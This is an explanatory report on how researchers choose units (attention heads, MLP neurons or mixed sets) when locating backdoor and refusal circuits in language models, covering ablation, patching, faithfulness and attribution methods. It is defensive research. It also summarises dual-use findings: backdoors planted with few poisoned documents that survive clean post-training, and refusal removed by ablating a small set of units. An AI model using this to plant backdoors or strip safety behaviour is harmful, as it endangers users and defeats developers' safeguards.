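# Attention heads, MLP neurons or both: choosing the unit when locating backdoor and safety circuits in language models

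## What a circuit is and how one is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its outputs. In circuit analysis, one of its main methods, researchers pick a behaviour of a language model and look for the circuit, the small group of parts that produces that behaviour. They test their answer by switching off either those parts or everything else. Some of these behaviours matter for safety. A developer who finds the parts behind a hidden backdoor might remove them and keep the rest of the model, and anyone who relies on a model to refuse dangerous requests has reason to ask how many parts that refusal depends on.

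Before searching for a circuit, researchers have to decide what counts as a part of the model. The parts may be layers, attention heads, single neurons, or heads in one place and neurons in another. In this report, a *unit* is the smallest piece that a method can keep or remove as a whole, and *granularity* is the size of that piece. The choice of unit affects both what a search can find and how much ability the model has left after researchers remove what they found.

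### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. It then computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers of a transformer as sharing a running sum at each token position, called the residual stream. The sum starts as the token's own vector. Each layer reads the current sum, computes something from it, and adds the result back. The stream does no processing of its own, and an early layer can pass information to a later one only through it.

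A layer works in two stages. In the attention stage, several attention heads run in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream. A head takes information from the stream at one token and adds it to the stream at another. For example, when the model reads "The Colosseum is in", it predicts the next word from the stream at "in", so a head may have to bring over the fact that an earlier word named the Colosseum.

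The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) stage processes each position separately. It expands the stream's vector into a longer list of hidden values, typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function, and maps the result back to the stream. An MLP neuron is one of these hidden values, taken after the nonlinear function. A layer has far more neurons than heads.

Because every contribution is added to a sum, a researcher can remove or replace one head's contribution without changing the rest of that layer. The later layers then compute on the altered sum. All the experiments below rely on this.

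### Circuits, ablation and patching

A circuit is a subset of a model's units that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a much-studied example in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the name that appears only once, in this case "Mary". The paper traces this behaviour to 26 heads. Some detect that a name occurs twice, some turn attention away from the repeated name, and some copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

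Ablating a unit means switching it off by replacing its output with zero, with the unit's average over some set of texts, or with the value it takes on another input. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros. They suspected that later parts of the model depend on a unit's usual average, so that setting the output to zero does more than remove information. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing reward models, similarly cautions that zeros push a model outside the range of states it normally occupies. Wang and colleagues instead used averages over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, which removed the information about who was who but kept the grammar.

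Activation patching takes the replacement value from one specific other run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts:

1. Run the model on the changed prompt, "The Louvre is in", and store the output of every unit.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one unit's output with the stored value.
3. Compare the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" with those of an undisturbed run.
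4. Repeat for the other units.

If the balance moves towards "Paris", the unit carries information about which landmark the sentence names. If nothing moves, the unit may be irrelevant, or it may do a job that is the same for both prompts, such as registering that the text is in English. So the pair of prompts decides what the experiment can detect. (A run for every unit gets expensive in a large model, and researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead.)

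One can also patch in the other direction, putting Colosseum values into the Louvre run to see which units are enough to bring back "Rome". Patching Louvre values into the Colosseum run shows which units the behaviour needs. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. For a backdoor, a natural pair of prompts is the same request with and without the trigger.

### Backdoors and refusal

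A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, or something less visible, such as a writing style. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) traces backdoors from image classifiers in 2019, through text classifiers, to today's generative models, where a trigger can make the model produce harmful answers, slanted opinions or exploitable code.

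Planting a backdoor takes little poisoned data. Davies and Gal (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, report that 250 malicious documents were enough for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained a model on a corpus that was 0.1% poisoned, then trained it into a command-line agent using only clean data. The agent behaved normally on clean inputs but still produced the attacker's command when the trigger was present. Ordinary testing would probably miss such a backdoor, which is much of the reason to look for the responsible units directly.

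The safety behaviour at issue is mainly refusal. Developers train models to decline harmful requests and answer ordinary ones, but they do not always succeed. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) deals with models that reject harmless requests because the requests resemble harmful ones. Refusal is a narrow stand-in for safety, but researchers can recognise and count it.

Researchers ablate a backdoor because the developer wants it gone. They ablate refusal, which the developer wants to keep, to measure how concentrated it is and how easily a model could lose it.

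### Attack success rate

For both backdoors and refusal, the usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of test prompts on which the unwanted behaviour occurs. For a backdoor, that is the planted behaviour, and for refusal, it is compliance with a harmful request. A successful ablation therefore lowers the ASR for a backdoor and raises it for refusal. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied both behaviours in two models of about 8 billion parameters. Ablating the units behind one backdoor in a Llama model lowered the ASR from 100% to 0%, and ablating the units behind refusal in the same kind of model raised it from 0.8% to 96.9%.

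The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on who judges the responses and how. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge must decide whether each response is a success. The judge can be a person, another language model, or a simple search for certain phrases. They argue that many published comparisons use ASRs that measure different things, and they note growing doubt about equating safety with refusal.

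Zhang's backdoor shows how much an attack success rate can depend on how successes are counted. The rate was roughly 92% for the largest model. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *新研究发现AI模型规模越大越易被预训练数据投毒，干净数据后训练难清除后门*, the team drew 32 samples for each prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the command. The rate for a single sample could be much lower.

In ablation experiments, an ASR of zero can also mean that the model is broken, because a model that can no longer write sentences cannot carry out a backdoor either. Yu and colleagues found this when they left out the part of their search method that keeps the on/off switches strictly binary during training. The ASR was still 0.0%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was also 0.0%, compared with 72.0% for the full method. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four options per question,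 accuracy was 25.9%, about what guessing would give, compared with 67.2% for the full method. They concluded that the model had collapsed and that the search had not found the backdoor.

In refusal experiments, a model damaged enough to produce gibberish can appear either to have kept its refusal behavior or to have lost it. A careful judge will not count gibberish as harmful compliance, so refusal appears to have survived. A judge that only searches for refusal phrases will find none and may count every response as a successful attack.

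### Removal, isolation and capability cost

Three tests follow from this, and a claim about a located set needs to say which of them the set has passed.

A removal test ablates the set and leaves the rest of the model running. If the behaviour vanishes, the set is a removal set. Redundant components can defeat this test. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that normally copy the name, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup heads, copied it instead.

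**Isolation.** Keep the set and ablate everything else. Does the behaviour still occur? If so, the set is a sufficient circuit. In practice the answer is a matter of degree, which researchers call faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that search for circuits, define it as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing)),

where m is a measure of the behaviour, such as the difference between two logits, and "nothing" is the model with every unit ablated. If the full model scores 5, the empty one 1 and the circuit 4, faithfulness is 3/4.

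In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin in favour of the right answer, while a random set of about the same size did hardly better than no heads. A larger set of 189 heads scored above 1, meaning it did better than the intact model. This can happen when a search leaves out units that work against the behaviour, such as the heads Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small. The score also depends on the kind of ablation. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which changing the kind of ablation reversed the ranking of search methods.

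To measure how much general capability a model loses when a candidate circuit's components are ablated, researchers commonly run benchmarks such as GSM8K, MMLU and HellaSwag (a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage) on the ablated model. These benchmarks can make a damaged model look better than it is. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) tries to turn off backdoors by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations, and warns that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the harm this does to written answers.

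An invented example shows how the tests can give different results. Suppose that a backdoor runs along two separate routes. On the first, head H1 carries information about the trigger to the end of the prompt, and neuron N1 turns that signal into the planted output. Head H2 and neuron N2 do the same on the second. Either route is enough to produce the output, and neither neuron responds to the other route's head. H2 also copies digits that the model needs for ordinary arithmetic.

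| Set | Removal | Isolation | Capability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1, N1 | fails: the other route still works | passes | none |
| H1, H2 | passes | fails: nothing produces the output | arithmetic suffers |
| H1, N2 | passes: each route has lost a part | fails: neither route is whole | none |
| H1, H2, N1, N2 | passes | passes | arithmetic suffers |

Someone who wants to clean the model should choose H1 and N2. Someone who wants to know how the backdoor works would learn little from that pair, since it contains only half of each route. Real results show a similar gap. For one backdoor in the Llama model, Yu and colleagues removed the behaviour by ablating 0.42% of the units, but the set that reproduced it on its own contained 1.7% of them.

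A search restricted to heads can no longer return H1 and N2, and the only removal set left is the one that damages arithmetic. Such a search also usually leaves the MLPs running, so N1 and N2 stay on, and H1 and H2 pass the isolation test that they fail in the table. Wang and colleagues left every MLP intact when they tested their 26 heads. When they ablated all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could not do the task.

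A search over neurons alone would work well in this example, because ablating N1 and N2 stops the backdoor and spares the arithmetic. But that depends on how the example was built. If the output step had fifty spare neurons, the two heads would be the easier target. For real models, experiments have to determine how the size of the unit changes the result of each test.

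## What a head, a neuron and a mixed set contain

In the invented example, H1 and N1 each counted as one unit, but in a real model a head is far bigger than a neuron. Researchers also disagree about what "neuron" refers to. Writing out the calculation inside a layer makes both points easier to see.

### Inside a head and an MLP

*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) describes the four steps of an attention head's computation. Let x_i be the residual stream vector at token i.

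1. Multiply each token's vector by three matrices to get a query q_i = x_i W_Q, a key k_i = x_i W_K and a value v_i = x_i W_V.
2. Compare the query at token i with the key at every token j up to i, and turn the results into weights that add up to one: a_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d), where d is the length of the query.
3. Average the values with those weights: z_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j.
4. Multiply by a fourth matrix and add the result, z_i W_O, to the stream.

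An attention head's queries and keys determine which tokens it takes information from, and its value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what it copies. A search that treats the head as one unit turns all of this on or off together, usually at the head's output.

Recent models use a gated MLP. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) gives the formula for a Llama-style model:

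MLP(x) = W_down [SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x]

Here ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The n-th entry of the list in square brackets is

h_n = SiLU(g_n · x) × (u_n · x),

where g_n and u_n are the n-th rows of W_gate and W_up. The MLP multiplies h_n by the n-th column of W_down, does the same for all the other entries, and adds everything up. So each neuron contributes one number per token, always along the same direction in the stream. Ablating the neuron with zero deletes that one term from the sum.

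### Four meanings of "neuron"

Most interpretability work uses "neuron" for the hidden value h_n. The word has at least three other uses, and a percentage of "neurons" means something different under each.

CircuitKIT, Seth and colleagues' software library, lets the user search at two levels. At node level, each attention head and each whole MLP gets one score. At neuron level, the attention units are a head's channels, which are the separate entries of z_i. For MLPs, the default setting scores the entries of the MLP's output vector, so a "neuron" is one dimension of what the MLP adds to the residual stream. The user can choose to score the hidden values h_n instead. Seth and colleagues chose the default because it takes less computation and treats attention and MLPs alike, measuring both where they meet the stream.

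One MLP setting switches off h_n, which removes one neuron's contribution to every dimension of the output. The other switches off an output dimension, which removes only a small part of every neuron's contribution.

Yu and colleagues have the broadest definition. In SafeSeek, any matrix W that turns an input x into σ(xᵀW), with σ the activation function, has as many neurons as it has output dimensions. This applies to attention matrices as well as MLP matrices, and the term "generalised neuron" keeps it apart from the narrower meanings. Applied to every matrix in a layer, the definition has some odd consequences:

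- In a gated MLP, the n-th output of W_gate and the n-th output of W_up are two generalised neurons, but setting either to zero makes h_n zero. Two switches control one hidden value.
- An output dimension of W_O does not belong to any single head. It collects a little from all the heads in the layer, so a list of attention neurons cannot always be translated into a list of heads.
- An output dimension of W_down is the same thing as CircuitKIT's default MLP neuron.

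### Sizes in Llama-3.1-8B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, 32 attention heads per layer and 14,336 hidden values per MLP for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) gives the same figures for Llama-3.1-8B and adds that each head has 128 channels and that the attention and MLP matrices have no bias terms.

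| Unit | Number in the model | Weights that serve only this unit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | 32 | 176,160,768 |
| Attention head | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| MLP neuron (hidden value) | 458,752 | 12,288 |
| Dimension of an MLP's output | 131,072 | 14,336 |
| Channel of a head | 131,072 | 4,096 |
| Generalised neuron | 1,376,256 | 4,096 or 14,336 |

An MLP neuron has 4,096 weights in each of three matrices, or 12,288 in total. A head has 4,096 × 128 weights in each of W_Q and W_O, or about 1.05 million in total, which is about as many as 85 MLP neurons have.

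That count leaves out W_K and W_V because heads in this model share them. Each layer has 32 heads but only eight sets of keys and values, so four heads, each with its own queries, use the same set. The Llama paper gives faster inference and a smaller key-value cache as the reasons. Yu and colleagues define a head by all four matrices, which is straightforward only when heads don't share any of them. In Llama, ablating one head's output leaves the shared keys and values intact for the other three, while deleting the key and value matrices would damage all four heads.

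Counting only W_Q and W_O matches what ablating a single head removes. A head has as many weights as 107 neurons if the count includes a quarter of the shared weights, and as many as 171 if it includes all of them. Units can also be compared by how many numbers they pass on at each token, which is 128 for a head and one for a neuron.

"3% of heads" and "0.4% of neurons" are not comparable on any of these measures. In Llama-3.1-8B, 3% of the heads is 31 heads, with about 32.5 million weights, and 0.4% of the MLP neurons is 1,835 neurons, with about 22.5 million. The first percentage is more than seven times the second, but the heads have less than one and a half times as many weights as the neurons. If "neuron" means generalised neuron, 0.4% is about 5,500 units, three times as many, and some of them may be in the attention stage.

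A mixed configuration, with attention divided into heads and the MLPs into hidden values, has 459,776 units. Only 1,024 of them (0.2%) are heads, although the heads have 16% of the weights counted in this way. A single percentage of units removed would reveal almost nothing about the heads, because removing every head, which would leave no attention, would count as only 0.2%. Yu and colleagues avoid this by reporting heads and neurons separately, and their search also penalises the two separately.

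The mismatch is worst when a whole MLP is a single unit. An MLP in Llama-3.1-8B has as many weights as 168 heads, yet CircuitKIT's node level gives one score to each MLP and one to each head. Early circuit work often treated MLPs the same way. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. They found that 45 units, 32 heads and 13 whole MLPs, accounted for 80% of the direct effect in favour of the right letter. They could describe many of the heads in some detail, but could say little about the MLPs except that most favoured one or two particular letters. Such a preference might come from a few neurons or from thousands. Lieberum and colleagues warned that treating an MLP as one unit hides which neurons are active and what each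 one does, and they recommended that later work use neurons or groups of neurons instead.

### Heads with more than one job

A search cannot remove part of a unit. Suppose a head in a backdoored model has 128 channels, of which 10 carry information about the trigger and 118 help the model keep track of who is speaking in a dialogue. Switching off the head stops the backdoor but also removes the 118 unrelated channels. If the trigger information runs through 20 such heads, a head search removes 2,560 channels to get rid of 200. Describing this as removing only 2% of the model's heads would understate the loss of unrelated channels.

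Measuring capability on GSM8K might not reveal the damage, since a model that no longer tracked which speaker was talking could score as well as before.

A search over channels would do better here, but only because the example puts the trigger in ten separate channels. A real head has no particular reason to do that, since applying any rotation to the 128 value channels and undoing it in W_O leaves the head's output exactly the same. The trigger could just as well occupy ten directions that each combine all 128 channels, and then no set of channels would separate it from the rest.

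Ahmad and colleagues avoid this problem by looking for directions instead of channels. They combine a head's matrices into one product for queries and keys and another for values and outputs. They then apply singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each with one input direction and one output direction. They train a mask that keeps as few pieces as possible while matching the full model's predictions. They tested this on GPT-2 small and treated the MLP matrices the same way.

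The mask achieved real compression on two of the three tasks. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, it kept about 9% of the directions, and accuracy was 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the full model. On a task about pronouns, it kept about 3% and lost almost no accuracy (0.75 against 0.77). The compression is doubtful for the third task, about which number is greater, because the mask kept about 5% of the directions but the exact-match score was only 0.33.

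They also looked inside one head that earlier work had linked to the name task, head 6 in layer 9:

- One direction separated names from action words, with average values of +3.5 for names and −4.4 for words like "went" and "gave".
- Another responded to names in general, and often more strongly to a first mention than to a repeat.
- The largest direction responded to the first token of the text, whatever it was.

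The first two directions have an obvious use in the name task, so they might serve a single function. The direction for the first token looks more like it serves a separate one, and Ahmad and colleagues found similar directions in other heads and layers regardless of the task. They say they have not established what each direction causes the model to do.

Lieberum and colleagues had found something similar in Chinchilla, a much larger model. When they compressed the queries and keys to three dimensions in the heads that pick out the correct letter, those heads performed as well as before on questions with answers labelled A to D. When random capital letters replaced the labels, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance, so the three dimensions did not capture everything the heads do. Ablating the heads to disable answers labelled A to D might therefore have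 disabled other things as well.

The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes that ablating one head can disrupt several unrelated functions. Its example is a head in a four-layer transformer that did different things in different contexts. The review adds that the problem appears to get worse as models grow. If so, searches over heads would be least precise in the large models that developers deploy.

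One job can also be spread over several heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided each weight matrix of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, which they trained so that only a few were needed for any given input. In the attention layer they studied most closely, no query or key piece was confined to one head. They note that this alone is weak evidence, because a piece can have weights in a head without doing anything important there.

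Their ablation is more convincing. One query piece and one key piece together seemed to direct attention to recent tokens. Ablating the query piece sharply reduced that attention in every head that had attended strongly to recent tokens, while ablating any other query piece made no distinguishable difference. The usual approach would have credited the behaviour to the single head that attends most to the previous token. If a backdoor worked like this, a head search would have to remove several heads to catch it, and would also remove whatever else those heads do.

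### Are neurons too tangled to use?

Lieberum and colleagues recommended smaller MLP units but added that a neuron might not be the right unit either. A network represents features, which are properties of the text such as being in French or mentioning a city. It can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern spread over many neurons. A single neuron then takes part in several patterns and responds to unrelated things. For some years, most researchers took this as a reason not to build circuits from neurons.

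The main alternative is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate small network that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. It turns a vector x into a much longer list of numbers,

f = g(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc),

where g is a simple nonlinear function and the matrix and the two offsets are learned. Training pushes most entries of f to zero while a second matrix rebuilds x from the few that remain. Each entry is called an SAE feature, and the hope is that it stands for one thing. The rebuilt vector is never exactly x, so circuits made of SAE features usually need an extra "error" unit for the part that the features miss.

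Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether this detour is necessary. They used Llama-3.1-8B and a standard benchmark on grammar, in which the model has to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. "The parents" should lead to "are", and "The parent" to "is". The benchmark has four sentence patterns, some of which put other nouns between the subject and the verb. For each pattern they did the following:

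1. Score every unit on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural.
2. Take the k units with the highest scores as the circuit.
3. Run the isolation test on 40 new pairs, setting all the other units of that kind to their averages. Faithfulness should be close to 1.
4. Run the removal test on the same pairs. The score, on the same scale, should be close to 0.
5. Repeat for different values of k and different kinds of unit.

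The units included MLP hidden values, MLP output dimensions, and features from SAEs with eight times as many entries as the vectors they were trained on.

Circuits of hidden values were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output dimensions. Using hidden values removed most of the gap between neurons and SAE features, and a better scoring rule removed the rest. With that rule, about 200 neurons, less than 0.05% of those in the model, were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. This count includes a neuron once for each position in the sentence where it is used. Arora and colleagues report supporting results for two Gemma models.

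Neurons got a bad reputation partly because earlier comparisons with SAEs defined them as dimensions of the MLP output rather than as hidden values. Arora and colleagues suggest that hidden values work better because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, which makes training more likely to align features with individual neurons. No such function acts separately on output dimensions or on the channels of a head. The finding is also a reason for caution about CircuitKIT's default setting, which uses output dimensions as MLP neurons.

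A second experiment tested whether the neurons have identifiable meanings. To answer a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The method returned 257 neurons for this question. The researchers picked out 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, using automatically written descriptions. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, while changing the "state" group did not alter its top answer. Across 50 questions of this type, adjusting one neuron in layer 23 usually switched the top answer from the capital to the state. The groups are weaker evidence than they look because the neurons in them were picked by hand, but the single-neuron result does not depend on them.

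This result may apply only partly to backdoors and refusal. The grammar task is narrow, with a choice between two forms of a verb. The attention heads also kept running while the researchers ablated neurons, and they moved information about the subject to the end of the sentence, so the 200 neurons are only the MLPs' part of the mechanism. If a backdoor's trigger appears early in a prompt, information about it must likewise move to later positions.

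The neurons in a small circuit can also serve other functions. Suppose that one of the neurons behind a backdoor responds both to the trigger phrase and to the Latin names of plants. Ablating it stops the backdoor but also makes the model worse at botany. Arora and colleagues' tests would not reveal this, since they measure only the behaviour under study. A neuron search cannot separate the neuron's two functions, just as a head search cannot separate the 118 uninvolved channels from the rest of their head. However, ablating the neuron removes only one direction in one layer, compared with 128 for the head.

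## Scoring units one at a time

A selector scores every unit and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The most direct score is the effect of patching only that unit's activation. This takes one run of the model per unit, so the compute required depends heavily on the size of the unit.

If one run of Llama-3.1-8B takes a tenth of a second, then for a single pair of prompts, patching all 1,024 heads one at a time takes under two minutes, and patching all 458,752 MLP neurons the same way takes almost 13 hours. For 100 pairs, the heads take about three hours and the neurons 53 days. Faster hardware shortens both times but leaves the ratio at 448 to 1. Researchers can therefore compute exact scores for heads, but they usually have to estimate scores for neurons.

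### Estimating scores from gradients

The usual estimate is attribution patching. Let a be a unit's output on the clean prompt, a′ its output on the changed prompt, and m the measure of the behaviour. Then

score = (a − a′) · ∂m/∂a.

The gradient ∂m/∂a is the rate at which m changes when a changes slightly. Multiplying it by the difference between the two outputs estimates how far m would fall if one patched the unit, assuming m changes at a constant rate between them. The output a is one number for a neuron and a vector for a head, in which case the dot stands for the dot product.

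A single backward pass gives the gradient for every unit. Scoring all the units takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, whether the model has a thousand units or half a million.

The assumption of a constant rate fails when a unit's output is already so large that a small change makes no difference (the unit is "saturated"). Suppose that m equals a up to a = 1 and stays at 1 after that. If a is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the changed one, patching the unit lowers m from 1 to 0, but the estimated score is zero because the gradient at a = 3 is zero.

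Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between a′ and a. With five evenly spaced points (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3), only the first lies on the slope, so the average gradient is 0.2 and the score is 0.6. With many points, the score approaches the correct value of 1.

Mueller and colleagues tested two versions of this with five points each. One moves the model's input in steps from the changed prompt to the clean one, so the compute it needs grows only with the number of points. The other moves the activations of one layer at a time, which multiplies the compute by the number of layers, to about 160 passes for a 32-layer model. Both need far less compute than running the model once per neuron.

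### Scoring connections

Many searches score the connections between units instead of the units themselves. Unlike a list of important heads, a list of important connections shows which head feeds which. But there are far more connections than units. In GPT-2 small, each of the twelve MLPs reads a 768-dimensional vector and has 3,072 neurons, so each MLP has 768 × 3,072 = 2,359,296 connections between its input and its neurons. This count leaves out the connections between neurons in different layers.

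*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, a search that tries removing connections one by one. According to Seth and colleagues, ACDC drops a connection if the model's behaviour stays within a set tolerance of the full model's, and it needs one run per connection tried. This is practical only with large units. The ACDC paper's version of a known circuit for comparing numbers in GPT-2 small has 262 connections. It splits each head into its query, key and value inputs but treats each MLP as a single block. Seth and colleagues' library offers ACDC only for whole heads and MLPs.

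### Comparing selectors across circuit sizes

A selector produces a ranking, and somebody still has to decide where to cut it. One selector may give the best circuit at 1% of the model and another at 10%. To avoid choosing a size, Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, runs the isolation test at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and plots faithfulness f against the share kept, k. It then computes two areas:

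- The integrated circuit performance ratio, CPR = ∫ f(k) dk, is the area under the curve. Higher is better. It rewards finding units that help the behaviour and, like faithfulness itself, can exceed 1.
- The integrated circuit-model distance, CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Zero is best. It rewards matching the full model, including the units that work against the behaviour.

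Both areas give equal weight to equal stretches of k, so circuits containing 50% to 100% of the model get half of the weight. A selector whose circuits failed completely below 1% and were perfect above it would have a CMD of only about 0.01. If ablating 0.42% of the units can remove a backdoor, nearly all the circuit sizes of interest are below 1%.

MIB also measures the size of different units by a common standard, the number of outgoing connections. A single dimension of a component's output counts as a proportional share of that component's connections. "Neuron" in MIB means any such dimension, not specifically a hidden value of an MLP. Selectors that keep connections did much better in the benchmark than selectors that keep these dimensions. On the name task in Llama-3.1-8B, the integrated-gradient method had a CMD of 0.01 for connections and 0.19 for dimensions. Mueller and colleagues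 think this is probably because keeping a dimension adds all of its outgoing connections to the circuit's size. MIB therefore does not show whether heads or MLP neurons make the better unit.

Exact patching did not always give the best result either. For the name task, it had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small, one of the best results, but 0.49 in a small Qwen model, where the integrated-gradient estimate scored 0.02. This may be because Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples, as it was so slow. They also note a deeper limit: even an exact score only describes what happens when one part changes and all the others stay the same.

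### Units that cover for each other

In the invented backdoor with two separate routes, ablating any one of the four units leaves the other route working. All four therefore get a removal score of zero, although together they are the whole mechanism. Patching in the other direction would find them, because inserting one head's triggered output into a clean run is enough to produce the planted text. But if a behaviour needs two units at once, patching in that direction gives both a score of zero, because restoring either one alone has no effect.

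*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) compares the first problem to a firing squad. If two soldiers both shoot a prisoner, the prisoner still dies when either one is stopped, so testing the soldiers one at a time would suggest that neither caused the death.

They found that the same thing happens within a single attention head. A head's attention weights have to add up to one, so lowering one raises the others. Suppose that a head puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 1. Suppressing the first token's score moves all the weight to the second, and the output is still 1. Only suppressing both changes it. The gradient has the same blind spot. For the score a_j of token j it is

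∂m/∂a_j = s_j Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k),

where s_k is the weight on token k and g_k is the effect of that weight on the output. The first two tokens have equal effects and the third has no weight, so every term is zero. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. A trigger phrase of several tokens that all carry the same signal could create this situation, and the parts of a head that locate the trigger would then look unimportant.

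Their correction, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the forward pass alone and changes the backward pass in three places:

1. It recomputes the attention weights with a flatter distribution, so that tokens with different values enter the sum and the gradient no longer cancels.
2. It holds fixed the factor by which the model rescales the residual stream before each stage. Otherwise, when one contribution shrinks, the rescaling enlarges the rest and hides part of the effect.
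3. It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If an input of 3 gives a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180, but the ordinary gradient credits the input with 360. The two factors in a gated MLP need the same correction.

On MIB, GIM achieved an average CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best integrated-gradient version, with about the same CMD. Its correction assumes that any disturbance affects all the interacting attention scores together, which Edin and colleagues admit will sometimes be wrong. They tested it on connections between large components, so its benefit for neuron scores is unknown.

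### Scoring sets instead of units

A more direct answer is to intervene on several units at once. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, patched pairs of units in GPT-2 small and subtracted the sum of the two separate effects from the effect of patching both. For pairs of heads, the difference reached about 0.005 on a measure of gender bias. The top tenth of the heads together scored about 0.11 on the same measure. For pairs of whole MLP layers, tested on other prompts, the difference ranged from about −37 to +11.

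They then compared three ways of choosing a set: taking the units with the best individual scores, repeatedly adding the unit that most improves the current set (greedy search), and learning a mask. For 40% of the heads in GPT-2 medium, the set chosen by individual scores had a value of 0.205, compared with 0.237 for greedy search and 0.233 for the mask. Greedy search took almost six hours, and the other two took less than three minutes each. Ranking heads individually gave a value about 14% lower than greedy search, which may be tolerable.

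For neurons, the individually ranked set's value levelled off while the mask's kept rising by orders of magnitude. These values are hard to interpret because the measure is a ratio of probabilities with no upper limit, and a very large value may mean only that the intervention has pushed one probability close to zero. The "neurons" are also dimensions of the MLP's output. In Arora and colleagues' grammar experiment, using output dimensions produced much larger circuits than using hidden values.

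When Yan and colleagues put heads and neurons into one pool, the search chose MLP neurons almost exclusively, even for very small sets. GPT-2 medium has 24,576 of these neurons and only 384 heads, and the neurons' combined effect was much stronger. To get a mixture, the researchers had to treat each layer's neurons as one unit. In a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, a set of ten units then contained eight heads and two whole MLPs. Finding a circuit with both heads and single neurons requires some way to keep the search from selecting almost only neurons.

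Adding another important head to a set can make the set worse. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) found this in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, where they studied how Pythia-410M, a small open model, shifts its preference between two answer words as the counts of two letters in the prompt change. They rated each set of heads by how much of the shift disappeared when they ablated the set, and by how closely they could reproduce the shift by patching the set. Within pools of eight promising heads, between 17% and 31% of the additions they checked lowered the rating.

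Some of those drops may reflect overshooting, which the rating penalises. But Yan and colleagues' results include a similar drop without that penalty. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the value of the individually ranked set fell from 0.450 to 0.366 as the set grew from 10% to 40% of the heads.

Li and colleagues' results also suggest that individual head scores are a reasonable starting point. Across 500 sampled sets of heads for each of four letter orders, the sum of the individual scores correlated with the measured effect of ablating the set at 0.84 to 0.92. Choosing eight heads jointly, rather than by individual sensitivity, improved the rating by at most 0.04.

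Selecting a circuit more exactly from the same scores seems to help little. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, replaced the usual greedy method of building a circuit with an exact optimiser. It found circuits with much higher total scores, but they were hardly more faithful. The researchers also rescored the connections on ten resamples of the data, and in two cases 9.1% and 6.5% of the connections switched between helping and hindering the task.

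### An audit of neuron selectors

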